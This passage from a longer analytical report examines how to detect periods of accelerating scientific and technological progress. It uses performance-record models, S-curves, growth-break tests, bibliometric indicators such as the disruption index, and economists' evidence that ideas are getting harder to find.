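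| Formula 1 racing circuits | 41 | 589,081 |
| Laboratory experiments in building a wheel | 56 | 1,400 |

In all nine sources, most waits between records were short, but a few were so long that they took up most of the attempts. The probability of a wait of w attempts falls roughly as 1/w^γ, with γ between 2 and 3. If γ is 2, a wait of 1,000 attempts is 1/100 as likely as a wait of 100. If every attempt had the same 1 percent chance of success, the 1,000-attempt wait would be about 1/8,000 as likely. Statisticians call a distribution with so many extreme values heavy-tailed.

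In all nine sources, the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than luck alone would produce. If attempts were random draws from an unchanging pool, the nth would set a record with probability 1/n, and n attempts would produce about ln n records (the natural logarithm of n). If each attempt had a fixed chance of beating the best so far, the number of records would grow in proportion to n.

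Records also clustered. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take. As a result, the number of records varied far more from task to task than it would have if records were independent.

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a simple model. In their model, a solution has a very large number of parts, each with a score, and its performance is the weighted sum of the scores. Each attempt is either a radical reset, which gives every part a new random score, or an incremental refinement, which redraws the score of one part of the best solution so far. Innovators keep working on that part until they improve it, then move on to the next.

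A part that nobody has worked on has one random score, so the first redraw beats it half the time. If that fails, the next redraw has to beat the better of two scores, which it does a third of the time. If that fails too, the one after it succeeds a quarter of the time. The probability of no improvement after w tries is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × w/(w+1), which equals 1/(w+1). An improvement moves the work to a fresh part, where the first redraw again succeeds half the time, so one record is often followed by several more. A part that already has a very good score can delay the next record for a long time.

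Summing 1/(w+1) over all waits w up to n gives an average wait of about ln n attempts, so n attempts produce about n/ln n records. Radical resets add very few records, because a random new solution has to beat everything before it. The table shows the results of the three formulas for two numbers of attempts. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the last column should be taken literally.

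| Assumption | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws (ln n) | 9.2 | 11.5 | 1.25 times |
| Yin and Wang's model (n/ln n) | 1,086 | 8,686 | 8 times |
| Fixed chance of success (n) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |

Under the model, records are fairly predictable in the short run. As long as the current wait is short compared with the task's whole history, there is about an even chance that the next record will come within as many attempts as have passed since the last one. That means within the next 20 attempts if 20 have passed, or within the next 500 if 500 have passed.

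In the model, the number of records is hard to predict in the long run because runs and stalls do not average out quickly. Yin and Wang derive a variance that grows as n²/(ln n)³, so the typical error, as a share of the average, shrinks only as 1/√(ln n). Leaving out constant factors again, this error is 33 percent at 10,000 attempts and 29 percent at 100,000. If records were independent, it would be at most about 3 percent and 1 percent, respectively. Two tasks of the same kind can therefore have very different numbers of records by chance.

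This makes a burst of records weaker evidence of fundamental progress. A burst is a good reason to expect more records soon, but it can happen in a field where nothing fundamental has changed. The same is true of a long stall.

The model also measures time in attempts rather than years. Suppose a field makes 1,000 attempts a year for ten years and then, with more money, 10,000 a year for the next nine. By the n/ln n formula, it sets about 109 records a year in the first period and 844 in the second. Measured by year, progress seems to have sped up nearly eightfold, even though people are searching exactly as they did before and each attempt is slightly less likely to set a record. The count also doesn't show how much each record improved on the last, so AlexNet counts the same as a gain of a hundredth of a point.

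Yin and Wang used the programming contests on very hard problems to test what the model implies about openness. Some contests showed everyone the best solution throughout, while others kept solutions secret for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as secret ones of the same length, which supports Donoho's case for sharing, at least in short contests. In closed data science contests, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply. Yin and Wang attribute the difference to the record holders' access to the best solution, but record holders are presumably also better at the task.

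Their regularities are less universal than the title suggests. Kaggle supplies 85 percent of the attempts, whereas the AI benchmarks average only 27 attempts each. Some of the clustering could also arise because tasks differ in difficulty, since easy tasks would have short waits throughout and hard ones long waits. Every task is scored in a fixed way, so the data cannot include revolutions in which researchers change what they are trying to measure.

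### S-curves

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The usual formula for this S-curve is y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where y is performance at time t, L is the limit, k sets the speed and m is the time when performance reaches half the limit. The relative growth rate at any time is k(1 − y/L). Far below the limit, this rate is almost equal to k, so the curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential.

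Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and at first grow by about 40 percent a year, but one has a limit of 100 and the other a limit of 1,000. After five years they reach 5.2 and 5.4. After ten years they reach 23 and 28, a difference that a couple of good or bad years could easily hide. Yet the first technology is then less than four years from the midpoint of its S-curve. After fifteen years they reach 61 and 135, and the difference is obvious. Fitting an S-curve to early data still produces an estimate of the midpoint, but that estimate depends almost entirely on noise.

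Even a visible slowdown can be misleading. A new design may take over when an old one levels off, as happened several times with particle accelerators. The measure may also have a limit: an error rate cannot fall below zero, so gains in percentage points must eventually shrink however well the field is doing. The ImageNet organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25 percent, but image recognition kept improving. AI benchmarks often level off this way, and researchers have to replace them with harder ones.

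### How fast technologies usually improve

A rate of improvement that is unusually fast in one field can be normal in another. Christopher Magee and colleagues measured 73 kinds of performance in 28 areas of technology. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), performance improved exponentially, but the yearly rates varied widely. Areas improved faster when their patents were more recent and other patents cited them more often.

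In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee used this kind of relationship to estimate rates of improvement where nobody had measured performance. They sorted United States patents into 1,757 areas of technology and estimated each area's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. Centrality covers several ways of ranking a point's importance in a network, according to MIT News. The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 percent, for software that manages computer networks. More than 60 percent of the areas improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, according to the American think tank ITIF (2020). At 12.5 percent, performance doubles in about six years.

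These estimates give a rough idea of ordinary rates of improvement, but they are predictions from patents rather than measurements of devices. Each is also a single rate drawn from patents granted over four decades, so it cannot show when a technology sped up. A field whose rate rises from 3 percent to 12 percent a year and stays there may have entered a new period, even though most software would still improve faster. If a field has improved by 100 percent a year for thirty years, it is fast but has not entered a new period.

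### Testing for a growth-rate change

One can separate a jump from a growth-rate change with a single equation:

log y = a + bt + J × [d + c(t − T)]

Here y is performance, t is the year and T is the year of the suspected change. J is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The old growth rate is b, the change in the growth rate is c, and the size of the jump is d. If nothing unusual happened, c and d are close to zero.

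For ImageNet, let y be 1 divided by the error rate and T be 2012. The natural logarithm of y rose by 0.09 a year before 2012 (b), jumped 0.36 above that trend in 2012 (d), and then rose 0.31 a year faster than before (c). These estimates use only the first and last result on each side of the change. The steeper trend had added more than the jump after about fourteen months, and about four times as much by 2017.

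The equation assumes one break between two steady rates. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) instead describes AI progress in which the growth rate keeps rising, and distinguishes this from curves such as t × e^(kt). That curve climbs faster than the exponential e^(kt), but its growth rate is k + 1/t, which falls over time. If the rate rises continuously, almost any choice of T will seem to reveal a change, so it helps to check whether the trend is straight on each side of the break.

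A practical test could go as follows:

1. Write down the measure, the test conditions, the suspected date and the number of later results that will decide the matter.
2. Plot the results on a logarithmic scale. For a score with a maximum, use the remaining error.
3. Estimate the old growth rate, and how much it varied from year to year, using only results from before the suspected date.
4. Estimate the new rate from the results after the jump, leaving out the jump itself.
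5. Compare the difference between the rates with the yearly variation.
6. Repeat the comparison with attempts or spending in place of years.
7. Repeat it on a second measure that uses different data.

The fifth step takes longer than people expect. If yearly gains vary independently with standard deviation s, the uncertainty in the difference between the two average rates is s × √(1/p + 1/q), where p and q are the numbers of years before and after the change. Suppose a field averaged 10 percent a year over ten years, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and then sped up to 20 percent. The difference of 10 points is 1.3 times the uncertainty after two years and 1.8 times after five. The ratio passes 2, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, in the seventh year. If the rate rose to 40 percent instead, the ratio would pass 2 in the first year. Yin and Wang found that records come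 in bursts. If yearly gains do too, they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Short series are the most common problem. Before AlexNet, ImageNet had two results, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so those results can't show how much the pace normally varied. Adding results from Pascal VOC, a similar contest that began in 2005 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*), would lengthen the series, but the measure would no longer be fixed because Pascal VOC used different images and categories.

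A change in the measure can also look like progress. ImageNet's organisers changed the categories in 2011 and again in 2012, then kept them the same. In 2014 the winning score for detecting several objects in one picture rose from 22.6 to 43.9, but the teams had more training data than the year before. The organisers therefore compared the 2013 winner's program on both sets of training data, and the larger set alone raised its score from 22.6 to 26.3. The same team's improved 2014 program reached 32.0 on the larger set. Running an old method under the new conditions is a good check whenever someone changes a test, and it takes little effort if the old code still works.

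Selection after the fact is harder to correct. People usually propose that a growth rate has changed because they have seen a striking stretch of a chart, and they pick the date, metric and interval that make it most striking. Suppose somebody tests 38 unrelated trends, none of which has changed, with a method that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 86 percent, and people will write about the trend that produced it. Searching each chart for its most dramatic date makes false alarms more likely still. The safest remedy is to name the trend and the date publicly, then judge the claim only on later results.

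## What can publications, citations and patents show?

Many fields have no performance records like those for aircraft or image recognition, but they do produce papers, citations and patents. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of such documents, have used these to build indicators of progress. A good indicator would rise during periods that historians accept as revolutionary, stay low during false starts, and distinguish the two early enough to be useful.

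### Counting papers

In the early 1960s Price showed that the number of scientific papers had grown roughly exponentially for some three centuries, doubling every ten to fifteen years. This growth makes every period look exceptional. If the literature doubles every fifteen years, half of all papers ever published are less than fifteen years old, regardless of how fast the science is progressing. A field's output is therefore worth noticing only if it grows much faster than science as a whole.

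Coccia (2018), in *The Laws of the Evolution of Research Fields*, counted papers that used the word "microbiome" (the microbes living in the human body). His fitted curve for 2002 to 2017 doubles about every thirteen months. Part of this growth is the spread of a new word, since the count starts from almost nothing in 2002 even though biologists had studied gut bacteria for much longer.

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published a method for separating real bursts in a word's use from random variation. It assumes that the word has a normal rate of use and a higher burst rate, then finds the sequence of normal and burst years that best explains the counts. Suppose a word normally appears in 1 percent of a field's papers, and in 2 percent during a burst. If 20 of 1,000 papers use it one year, the burst explanation fits better by 20 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 980 × ln(0.98/0.99), or about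 3.9. The method then subtracts a penalty for entering a burst, which in its simplest version is the logarithm of the number of years in the data. For thirty years the penalty is 3.4, so the method identifies a burst. If only 15 papers had used the word, the fit would have improved by 0.4, and the word would have had to stay at that level for nine years to count as a burst.

Kleinberg's method can distinguish a burst of papers from random fluctuation, but not a real advance from a scientific error. It would very probably have detected a burst for quantum mechanics in 1926, but also for polywater around 1970 and cold fusion in 1989. Paper counts also rise during false starts because a surprising claim attracts people who want to extend, explain or refute it, and all of them publish.

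### The age of references

In 1970 Price proposed another indicator, now known as Price's index, which is the share of references that are no more than five years old. He reasoned that researchers at a fast-moving frontier build mainly on recent results, while scholars elsewhere keep returning to old works. He found values of around 60 to 70 percent in physics and biochemistry and much lower ones in the humanities. Quantum mechanics fits the idea well, since anyone applying Schrödinger's equation in the summer of 1926 was using a paper a few months old.

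Price's index can also be high simply because a field's literature is growing quickly. Suppose authors pick their references at random from everything their field has published. If the literature doubles every fifteen years, 21 percent of the references will be at most five years old, compared with 69 percent if it doubles every three years. Someone writing about polywater in 1970 had very little old work on the subject to cite, so the index would have been high for polywater as well.

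The baseline also changes, because the average age of references has risen over the last century, as Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. A field whose references are getting slightly older may therefore still be speeding up relative to its neighbours. The fairest comparison is with other fields in the same year, after allowing for how fast each is growing.

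### The disruption index

The disruption index is a citation measure of whether later work cites a paper in place of its predecessors or along with them. For any paper, one sorts later papers into three groups and counts them, usually over five years:

- F, the papers that cite it but none of its references
- B, the papers that cite both it and at least one of its references
- R, the papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

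The index is D = (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B is the number that cite both the new paper and older papers it builds on, and R is the number that cite only those older papers. D runs from −1 to 1. If F is 3 and B and R are both 1, then D = (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. If F were 1 and B were 3, with R unchanged, D would be −0.4, and the new paper would count as consolidating earlier work.

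Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix scores 0.62 on the index. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22, because people who used the method kept citing the theorems behind it. The index is meant to distinguish these two kinds of contribution, but an observer who looked only for high scores would miss papers like Kohn and Sham's. Important work does score higher on average. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) reports an average of 0.131 for Nobel-winning papers and 0.040 for ordinary papers. A list of 37 landmark patents averages 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents.

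A few stray citations can produce scores well above those averages. Larrègue and Gingras give the example of a paper that scores 0.33, far more than the Nobel average, with only three relevant later papers, two that cite it alone and one that cites it with its references. They also reanalysed data from a study of scientists' ages and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5 and 56 percent. India and China, the two large countries the study had singled out, had shares of 34.3 and 26.9 percent, though not necessarily in that order. They suggest that researchers in smaller or poorer systems may cite local work instead of the standard international work. This is a strong objection to ranking countries by the index. It is a weaker objection to comparing a large field with its own past, although citing habits within a field also change.

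### Has science become less disruptive?

In a 2023 *Nature* study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that both had become much less disruptive. The average disruption score for papers fell by 92 to 100 percent between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. For patents it fell by 79 to 92 percent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works hardly changed while the total number of works grew, so their share shrank.

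*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the decline to missing references. Suppose the database lost the new paper's reference list in the example above. All four papers that cite it would then appear to cite it without its predecessors, the fifth would no longer be counted, and D would become 4/4 = 1. If older records have more of these gaps, the average score will fall as record-keeping improves, even if research has not become less disruptive.

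A fault in plotting software had hidden the problem. The published histograms omitted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents that scored exactly 1, although the averages included them. Holst and colleagues then looked up random samples of works that the databases listed without references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references. When they removed the works scoring 1, the decline in scores almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

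Park and colleagues reply that the critics' open database, SciSciNet, contains about three times as many works without references as their own data. Many of these are editorials, obituaries and book reviews, which normally cite nothing, and the critics' sample includes 456 *For Dummies* guides. Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original result, includes 48 of the critics' hundred sampled papers and has the references for 45 of those. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical correction to their own original data, the score still fell, by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents.

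This counters the claim that no decline remains, but the remaining decline is much smaller than the one first reported. The original averages fell by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, so the remaining fall of 0.082 is about a fifth as large. For patents, about half of the original decline remains. Missing references may not explain the whole difference, because the regression also adjusts for other changes in citing habits.

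Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a problem that would exist even if every record were complete. Reference lists have grown longer: the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer lists produce more papers that cite a work's predecessors without citing the work itself, which increases R. In the example, if R rises from 1 to 6, D falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although nobody has changed their opinion of the new paper. One can write the index as

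D = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

The numerator always lies between −1 and 1, but R / (F + B) grows roughly in proportion to the length of reference lists, so D drifts towards zero as those lists get longer. Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found a very slight rise in disruptiveness after 2005.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) answers that this sample begins after the steepest part of the decline and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references. Park and colleagues also recalculated the index without R and still found a decline. But leaving out R removes only part of the problem, because an author with room for fifty references is also more likely to cite a paper together with its predecessors, which increases B.

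*Nature* published a version of the missing-references critique, along with a reply, on 12 August 2026, three years after the critics submitted it. Its title is now milder and says that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. The critics' university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), quotes one of them as saying that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, Park's business school, calls the remaining decline large and statistically significant. *The Economist* reported both positions and called the question moot.

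Wu and colleagues list 105 studies, most of which report a decline, including some that use texts, products or music instead of citations. A single mistake is unlikely to explain that much agreement, but the list is far from 105 independent confirmations. Twenty studies use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and three of the list's five authors also wrote the 2023 paper. Similar measures can also share a fault. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) tried several alternative measures on physics journals, and nearly all of the measures fell over time, even those that agreed poorly about individual papers. A change in how physicists cite could produce that pattern.

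The average disruption score probably did decline, but it is much less clear that innovation declined with it. An average for all of science is also little help in judging whether one field has sped up. The exceptions in the inventory are more relevant to that question. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and another found a similar rise in fetal surgery. But a third found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades, so the index doesn't show a consistent trend even within AI.

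### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy looked for American patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. Because this method doesn't use citations, they could study patents back to 1840, a century before patents routinely listed citations.

Their program turns each patent into a list of terms and gives more weight to terms that were rare in earlier patents. A term that later became common therefore still counts as unusual in the first patents that used it. The program then compares patents by their weighted terms. A patent's importance is its total similarity to patents from the next ten years divided by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. Suppose three patents have the following total similarities.

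| Patent | To earlier patents | To later patents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new device that others develop | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| A small change to a popular device | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| An odd idea that nobody takes up | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Kelly and colleagues classify patents as breakthroughs if their text resembles later patents much more than earlier ones, and count these breakthroughs over time. The count rises in the 1880s with electricity and transport, in the 1920s and 1930s with chemicals and electricity, and after 1980 with computers and communications. These waves match what historians of technology already believed, even though the method wasn't given the dates. No citation measure has done as well at identifying periods of progress, as opposed to single important works.

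The method has not been tested as rigorously on false starts. If thousands of companies patented a technology and then abandoned it, the early patents would also resemble later ones. The method is also slow, because a patent granted in 2026 will not have its full score until 2036. A shorter window would give an earlier answer but make a lasting change harder to distinguish from a fashion.

Kelly's measure and the disruption index seem to contradict each other about computers, but both may be right, since Kelly's measure counts exceptional patents and the disruption figures are averages. Kelly and colleagues find a wave of breakthroughs between 1980 and 2010, when the average disruption score of patents in computers and communications fell from 0.30 to 0.06. If a field produces ten times as many patents but only twice as many breakthroughs, its average score will probably fall even though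 it is advancing faster. Counting exceptional works therefore makes more sense as a way to recognise a fast period.

### Crowded fields

Johan Chu and James Evans argue in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that publishing too many papers can slow a field's progress. Researchers can read only a small part of what is published in a large field, so they rely on well-known papers. New ideas compete for the remaining attention, and few hold it long enough for others to develop them.

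Chu and Evans examined how citation patterns vary with the size of a field, using about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, 11.9 percent at 50,000 and 16.7 percent at 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. The few that did usually rose quickly instead of gaining readers gradually.

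AI is easily large enough for this to matter. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, counted about 242,000 AI publications in 2023. If Chu and Evans are right, a good idea that differs from the dominant methods could go unnoticed for years, and the field could be moving more slowly than its size suggests. But they measured attention and inferred the effect on progress. Image-recognition error fell quickly while the literature was growing, so crowding doesn't prevent rapid improvement on problems with an agreed score. It may do more harm to ideas that don't improve a score straight away.

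Concentrated citations can also be a good sign. Jurgens and colleagues took it as a sign of rapid-discovery science when language researchers began comparing their work with the same few papers. Either interpretation can be right, depending on the field, and how often the most-cited papers change helps to show which applies. A field that agrees on its standard papers but replaces them every few years is probably advancing. If the same papers remain the most cited for twenty years, the field may be stuck, or it may have found a foundation that still works.

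Citations are also less reliable in AI because companies don't publish everything they know. One study in Wu and colleagues' inventory found that AI researchers produced less disruptive papers after moving from universities to industry. This could be because their work became less original or because their employers kept the best of it secret, and citations don't show which.

### Gaps between concepts

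Some researchers have tried to identify promising work from its subject matter instead of waiting for citations. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 34 million papers published between 1900 and 2020 to build a network of concepts, in which two concepts are linked once a paper has dealt with both. Sometimes a new link completes a ring of concepts that still has no links across the middle. The paper calls this empty middle a knowledge gap, and finds such gaps with persistent homology, a mathematical technique for detecting holes in data.

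In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small case of a routing problem, finding a path that visits every point once. Earlier papers had linked DNA computing to this problem only indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman linked the two directly, which completed a ring of five concepts. In 1997 a paper on simulating Boolean circuits with DNA added a link across the ring and closed the gap inside it.

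Only 0.84 percent of papers open a gap, about twice the share found when the researchers shuffled the concepts at random. Gap-opening papers receive fewer citations than comparable papers in their first five years but more over twenty, so an observer relying on early citation counts would undervalue them. They are also 57 percent more likely to be among the most-cited 1 percent. If 1 in 100 ordinary papers reaches that group, about 1.6 in 100 gap-opening papers do. The difference is clear across millions of papers, but it is a weak guide to whether any single paper will be highly cited.

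The share of papers that open gaps doesn't identify periods of rapid progress well. It rose from 1900 to 1930 in the shuffled data as well as the real data, so the new physics may not explain the rise. Medicine and computer science have low shares because they publish so much. How quickly a field closes its gaps may be more useful, since Kedrick and colleagues find that gaps close sooner in fast-moving fields. But larger fields have more people to close gaps, so this measure would also need a correction for size.

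### Does knowledge grow linearly?

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) claims that knowledge grows by about the same amount each year even though the number of papers grows exponentially. The study analysed 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents with a knowledge quantification index. The index is the entropy of the citation network's connections (a measure of how evenly they are spread over the papers) minus the entropy that remains once one knows how the network is organised. A more organised network has a higher index.

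The linear result may come largely from the mathematics of the index. The index can't exceed the entropy of the literature, which is at most log₂ N for N papers. This ceiling is about 28 for 213 million papers and rises by one each time the literature doubles. If the literature doubles at regular intervals, the ceiling rises linearly, so the index couldn't grow exponentially for long even if knowledge did. Kang and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use the index. They looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no clear change in how long the proofs took. But the sample is small, comes from one field, and leaves out conjectures that are still unproved.

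Their other finding is more useful for recognising fast periods. Within single fields, the index rises linearly, with occasional changes of slope that correspond to growth-rate changes in a performance record. These changes often come near major breakthroughs, and they are more common when a field has recently produced a paper with a very high disruption score. The number of papers shows no distinctive change at these points, which suggests that the structure of citations contains information that a simple count does not capture. However, locating a change of slope takes several years of later data. The link with disruption scores is also not fully independent confirmation, because the index and the disruption score come from the same citations.

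### Which indicators to trust, and when

Nobody has measured how often these indicators are misleading across a fair sample of fields, so the table's third column is a judgement based on the cases above. The indicators that give results soonest come first.

| Indicator | Time before one can use it | How often it would mislead | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper counts and burst detection | About a year | Very often | Mistaking a popular claim for a correct one |
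| Price's index | One or two years | Often | Mistaking growth for progress |
| Speed of closing gaps | A few years | Unknown, probably often | Favouring large fields |
| Disruption index | Five years or more | Often over long periods, less within one field and decade | Mistaking changes in citing for changes in science |
| Turnover of the most-cited papers | Five to ten years | Fairly often | Mistaking a sound foundation for stagnation |
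| Slope of the knowledge index | Probably five to ten years | Unknown | Depending on a single untested measure |
| Text of patents | Ten years | Probably least often | Counting ideas that many people copied and later dropped |

The two fastest indicators, bursts of papers and Price's index, also tend to mislead at the same time, because both rise when many people suddenly start publishing on a new subject. A high Price's index therefore adds little evidence to a burst of papers unless the index is corrected for growth.

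## Can such periods recur, or is discovery getting harder?

Citations and patents can help an observer recognise a period of rapid progress only if such periods still happen. Some scientists and economists think these periods have ended or are becoming rare, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. If they are right, an observer today would need stronger evidence that a new period has begun than an observer needed in 1925.

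### Molecular biology after 1968

In 1968 Gunther Stent published an article in *Science* called "That Was the Molecular Biology That Was", and the next year he extended its argument in a book, *The Coming of the Golden Age*. According to the chemist Richard Dickerson, who reviewed the book, Stent divided the field's history into four periods. In the classic period the gene was an abstract concept. In the romantic period even physicists wondered whether explaining it would take new laws of nature. The dogmatic period began with the double helix. Stent thought an academic period had now followed, in which researchers would fill in details.

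Stent reasoned that some sciences have a limited subject. Geographers cannot go on discovering continents, and by the mid-1960s geneticists knew in outline what they had most wanted to know, which was how genes store, copy and use information. Stent thought the brain was the one great biological problem left, and he moved into neuroscience in mid-career, according to BrainFacts' *Gunther Stent*. He also expected progress in general to end. As Kirkus Reviews' *The Coming of the Golden Age* explains, he traced progress to a drive to conquer a hostile nature and thought people would lose that drive as progress made life easier.

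Genotopia's *Recombinant Gold* calls this one of the most spectacularly inaccurate predictions in modern science. Jonathan Beckwith isolated a single gene in 1969, and in 1970 Hamilton Smith found an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it.

Stent was right that the main question had an answer, since nobody has overturned the double helix or the genetic code, but wrong that only details remained. Smith's enzyme came out of research into why some bacteria resist certain viruses, which had seemed a minor puzzle. One molecular biologist of that generation told Web of Stories that he and his colleagues had expected the rest to be routine, but that routine work produces important problems nobody can foresee.

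A group of British experts judged the field very differently from Stent. They wrote in 1968 that biology was "as dynamic and productive" as physics had been in the first 25 years of the century (quoted in Olby, *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, 1990). Their forecast was better than Stent's, though he knew the subject at least as well.

Stent's error, like Michelson's in 1894, shows that experts can declare a field finished too early, but it does not show that every field will revive. People remember both predictions because they failed. They rarely quote the anatomists who thought that their colleagues had found all the large bones and organs of the human body, because those anatomists were right.

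### Horgan's *The End of Science*

In *The End of Science* (1996), the American journalist John Horgan applied Stent's argument to science as a whole. He thought that researchers had already found the main outlines of nature in relativity, quantum mechanics, the Big Bang, evolution and DNA. He expected later work to extend these theories without replacing them, and he thought that theorists who tried to go further, for instance with string theory, would produce ideas that nobody could test.

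Horgan defended this view years later in Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, arguing that physics had become a victim of its own success because it had worked out to an astonishing degree how reality works. He allowed one exception, astronomers' unexpected finding in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He called this the most thrilling discovery of recent decades and the kind of anomaly that could lead to a revolution, but said it had so far remained an odd twist in the existing theory.

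His record on physics is fairly good. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of all the forces, and he won. The experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012 and gravitational waves in 2015 confirmed theories that were decades old.

But it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. He can call a discovery normal science if it fits an existing theory, or an anomaly that has not yet changed anything if it doesn't. A revolution would refute him only after physicists had agreed on a new theory, which may take decades. His thesis also concerns basic explanations, and a field's methods can change while its basic explanations stay the same. Biologists can now edit genes cheaply and predict the shapes of most proteins by computer, and neither ability required a new theory of life.

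### The rising cost of steady progress

Economists have a different argument, based on measurements of research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated research productivity for crops, medicine, computer chips, companies and the American economy as a whole. They measured effort as research spending divided by the average pay of graduates, so effort stays the same if spending and pay both double.

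Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35 percent a year compounded continuously, stayed close to constant from 1971 to 2014, while the effort behind it rose 18-fold. The table gives this and other results from their fuller working paper.

| Case | Years | Effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity |
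|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | Fell by a factor of 41 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | Fell by a factor of 18 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23 | Fell by a factor of 52 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6 | Fell by a factor of 12 |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | Rose by a factor of about 1.7 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | Fell by a factor of 5 |
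| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 | Fell by a factor of 25 |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | 3.8 | Fell by a factor of 9 |

The direction of change is the same almost everywhere, but its size is uncertain. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues gave a factor of 75 for chips, rather than 18. In the later version, the factor is 8 if one counts only the research most closely tied to semiconductors, and about 350 if one counts only Intel's. The Intel figure means little, because Intel was a new company in 1971 with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

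The results for companies are the weakest, because a newly listed company usually grows fast and then slows down as it fills its market. This slowdown would look like falling research productivity even if the company's researchers were as inventive as ever. The crop and medical results don't have this problem. Nintil mentions a later study that used the same method and found similar declines in Germany and China.

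### Why steady growth needs growing effort

Economists describe this pattern with a short equation:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of knowledge or technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. The exponent β measures how much harder growth becomes as knowledge accumulates. In many older growth models, λ is 1 and β is 0, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever.

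If β is above zero, they cannot. For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of knowledge. These must balance, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

If effort stops growing, the only steady growth rate is zero. Knowledge still increases, but at an ever slower percentage rate.

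Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. The American economy grew by about 1.5 percent a year while its research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is more than 3. By this measure, chips were easier to keep improving than the economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because companies wanted better chips badly enough to keep hiring researchers. Research productivity still falls if λ is set to 0.75, by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8 for chips and by 4.1 percent instead of 5.3 for the economy.

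If the chip industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, then with β at 0.2, yearly growth in chip density would have slowed from 35 percent to about 9 percent by 2014. Density would have risen about a thousandfold over that period, but it actually rose more than three-million-fold.

A field in which a fixed number of people produce a thousandfold improvement does not seem to be running out of ideas. According to a review for the OECD, the main dispute is over whether to measure progress by percentage growth. Both sides accept that constant percentage growth has usually needed rising effort, but they disagree about whether a constant number of researchers should be expected to produce it. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

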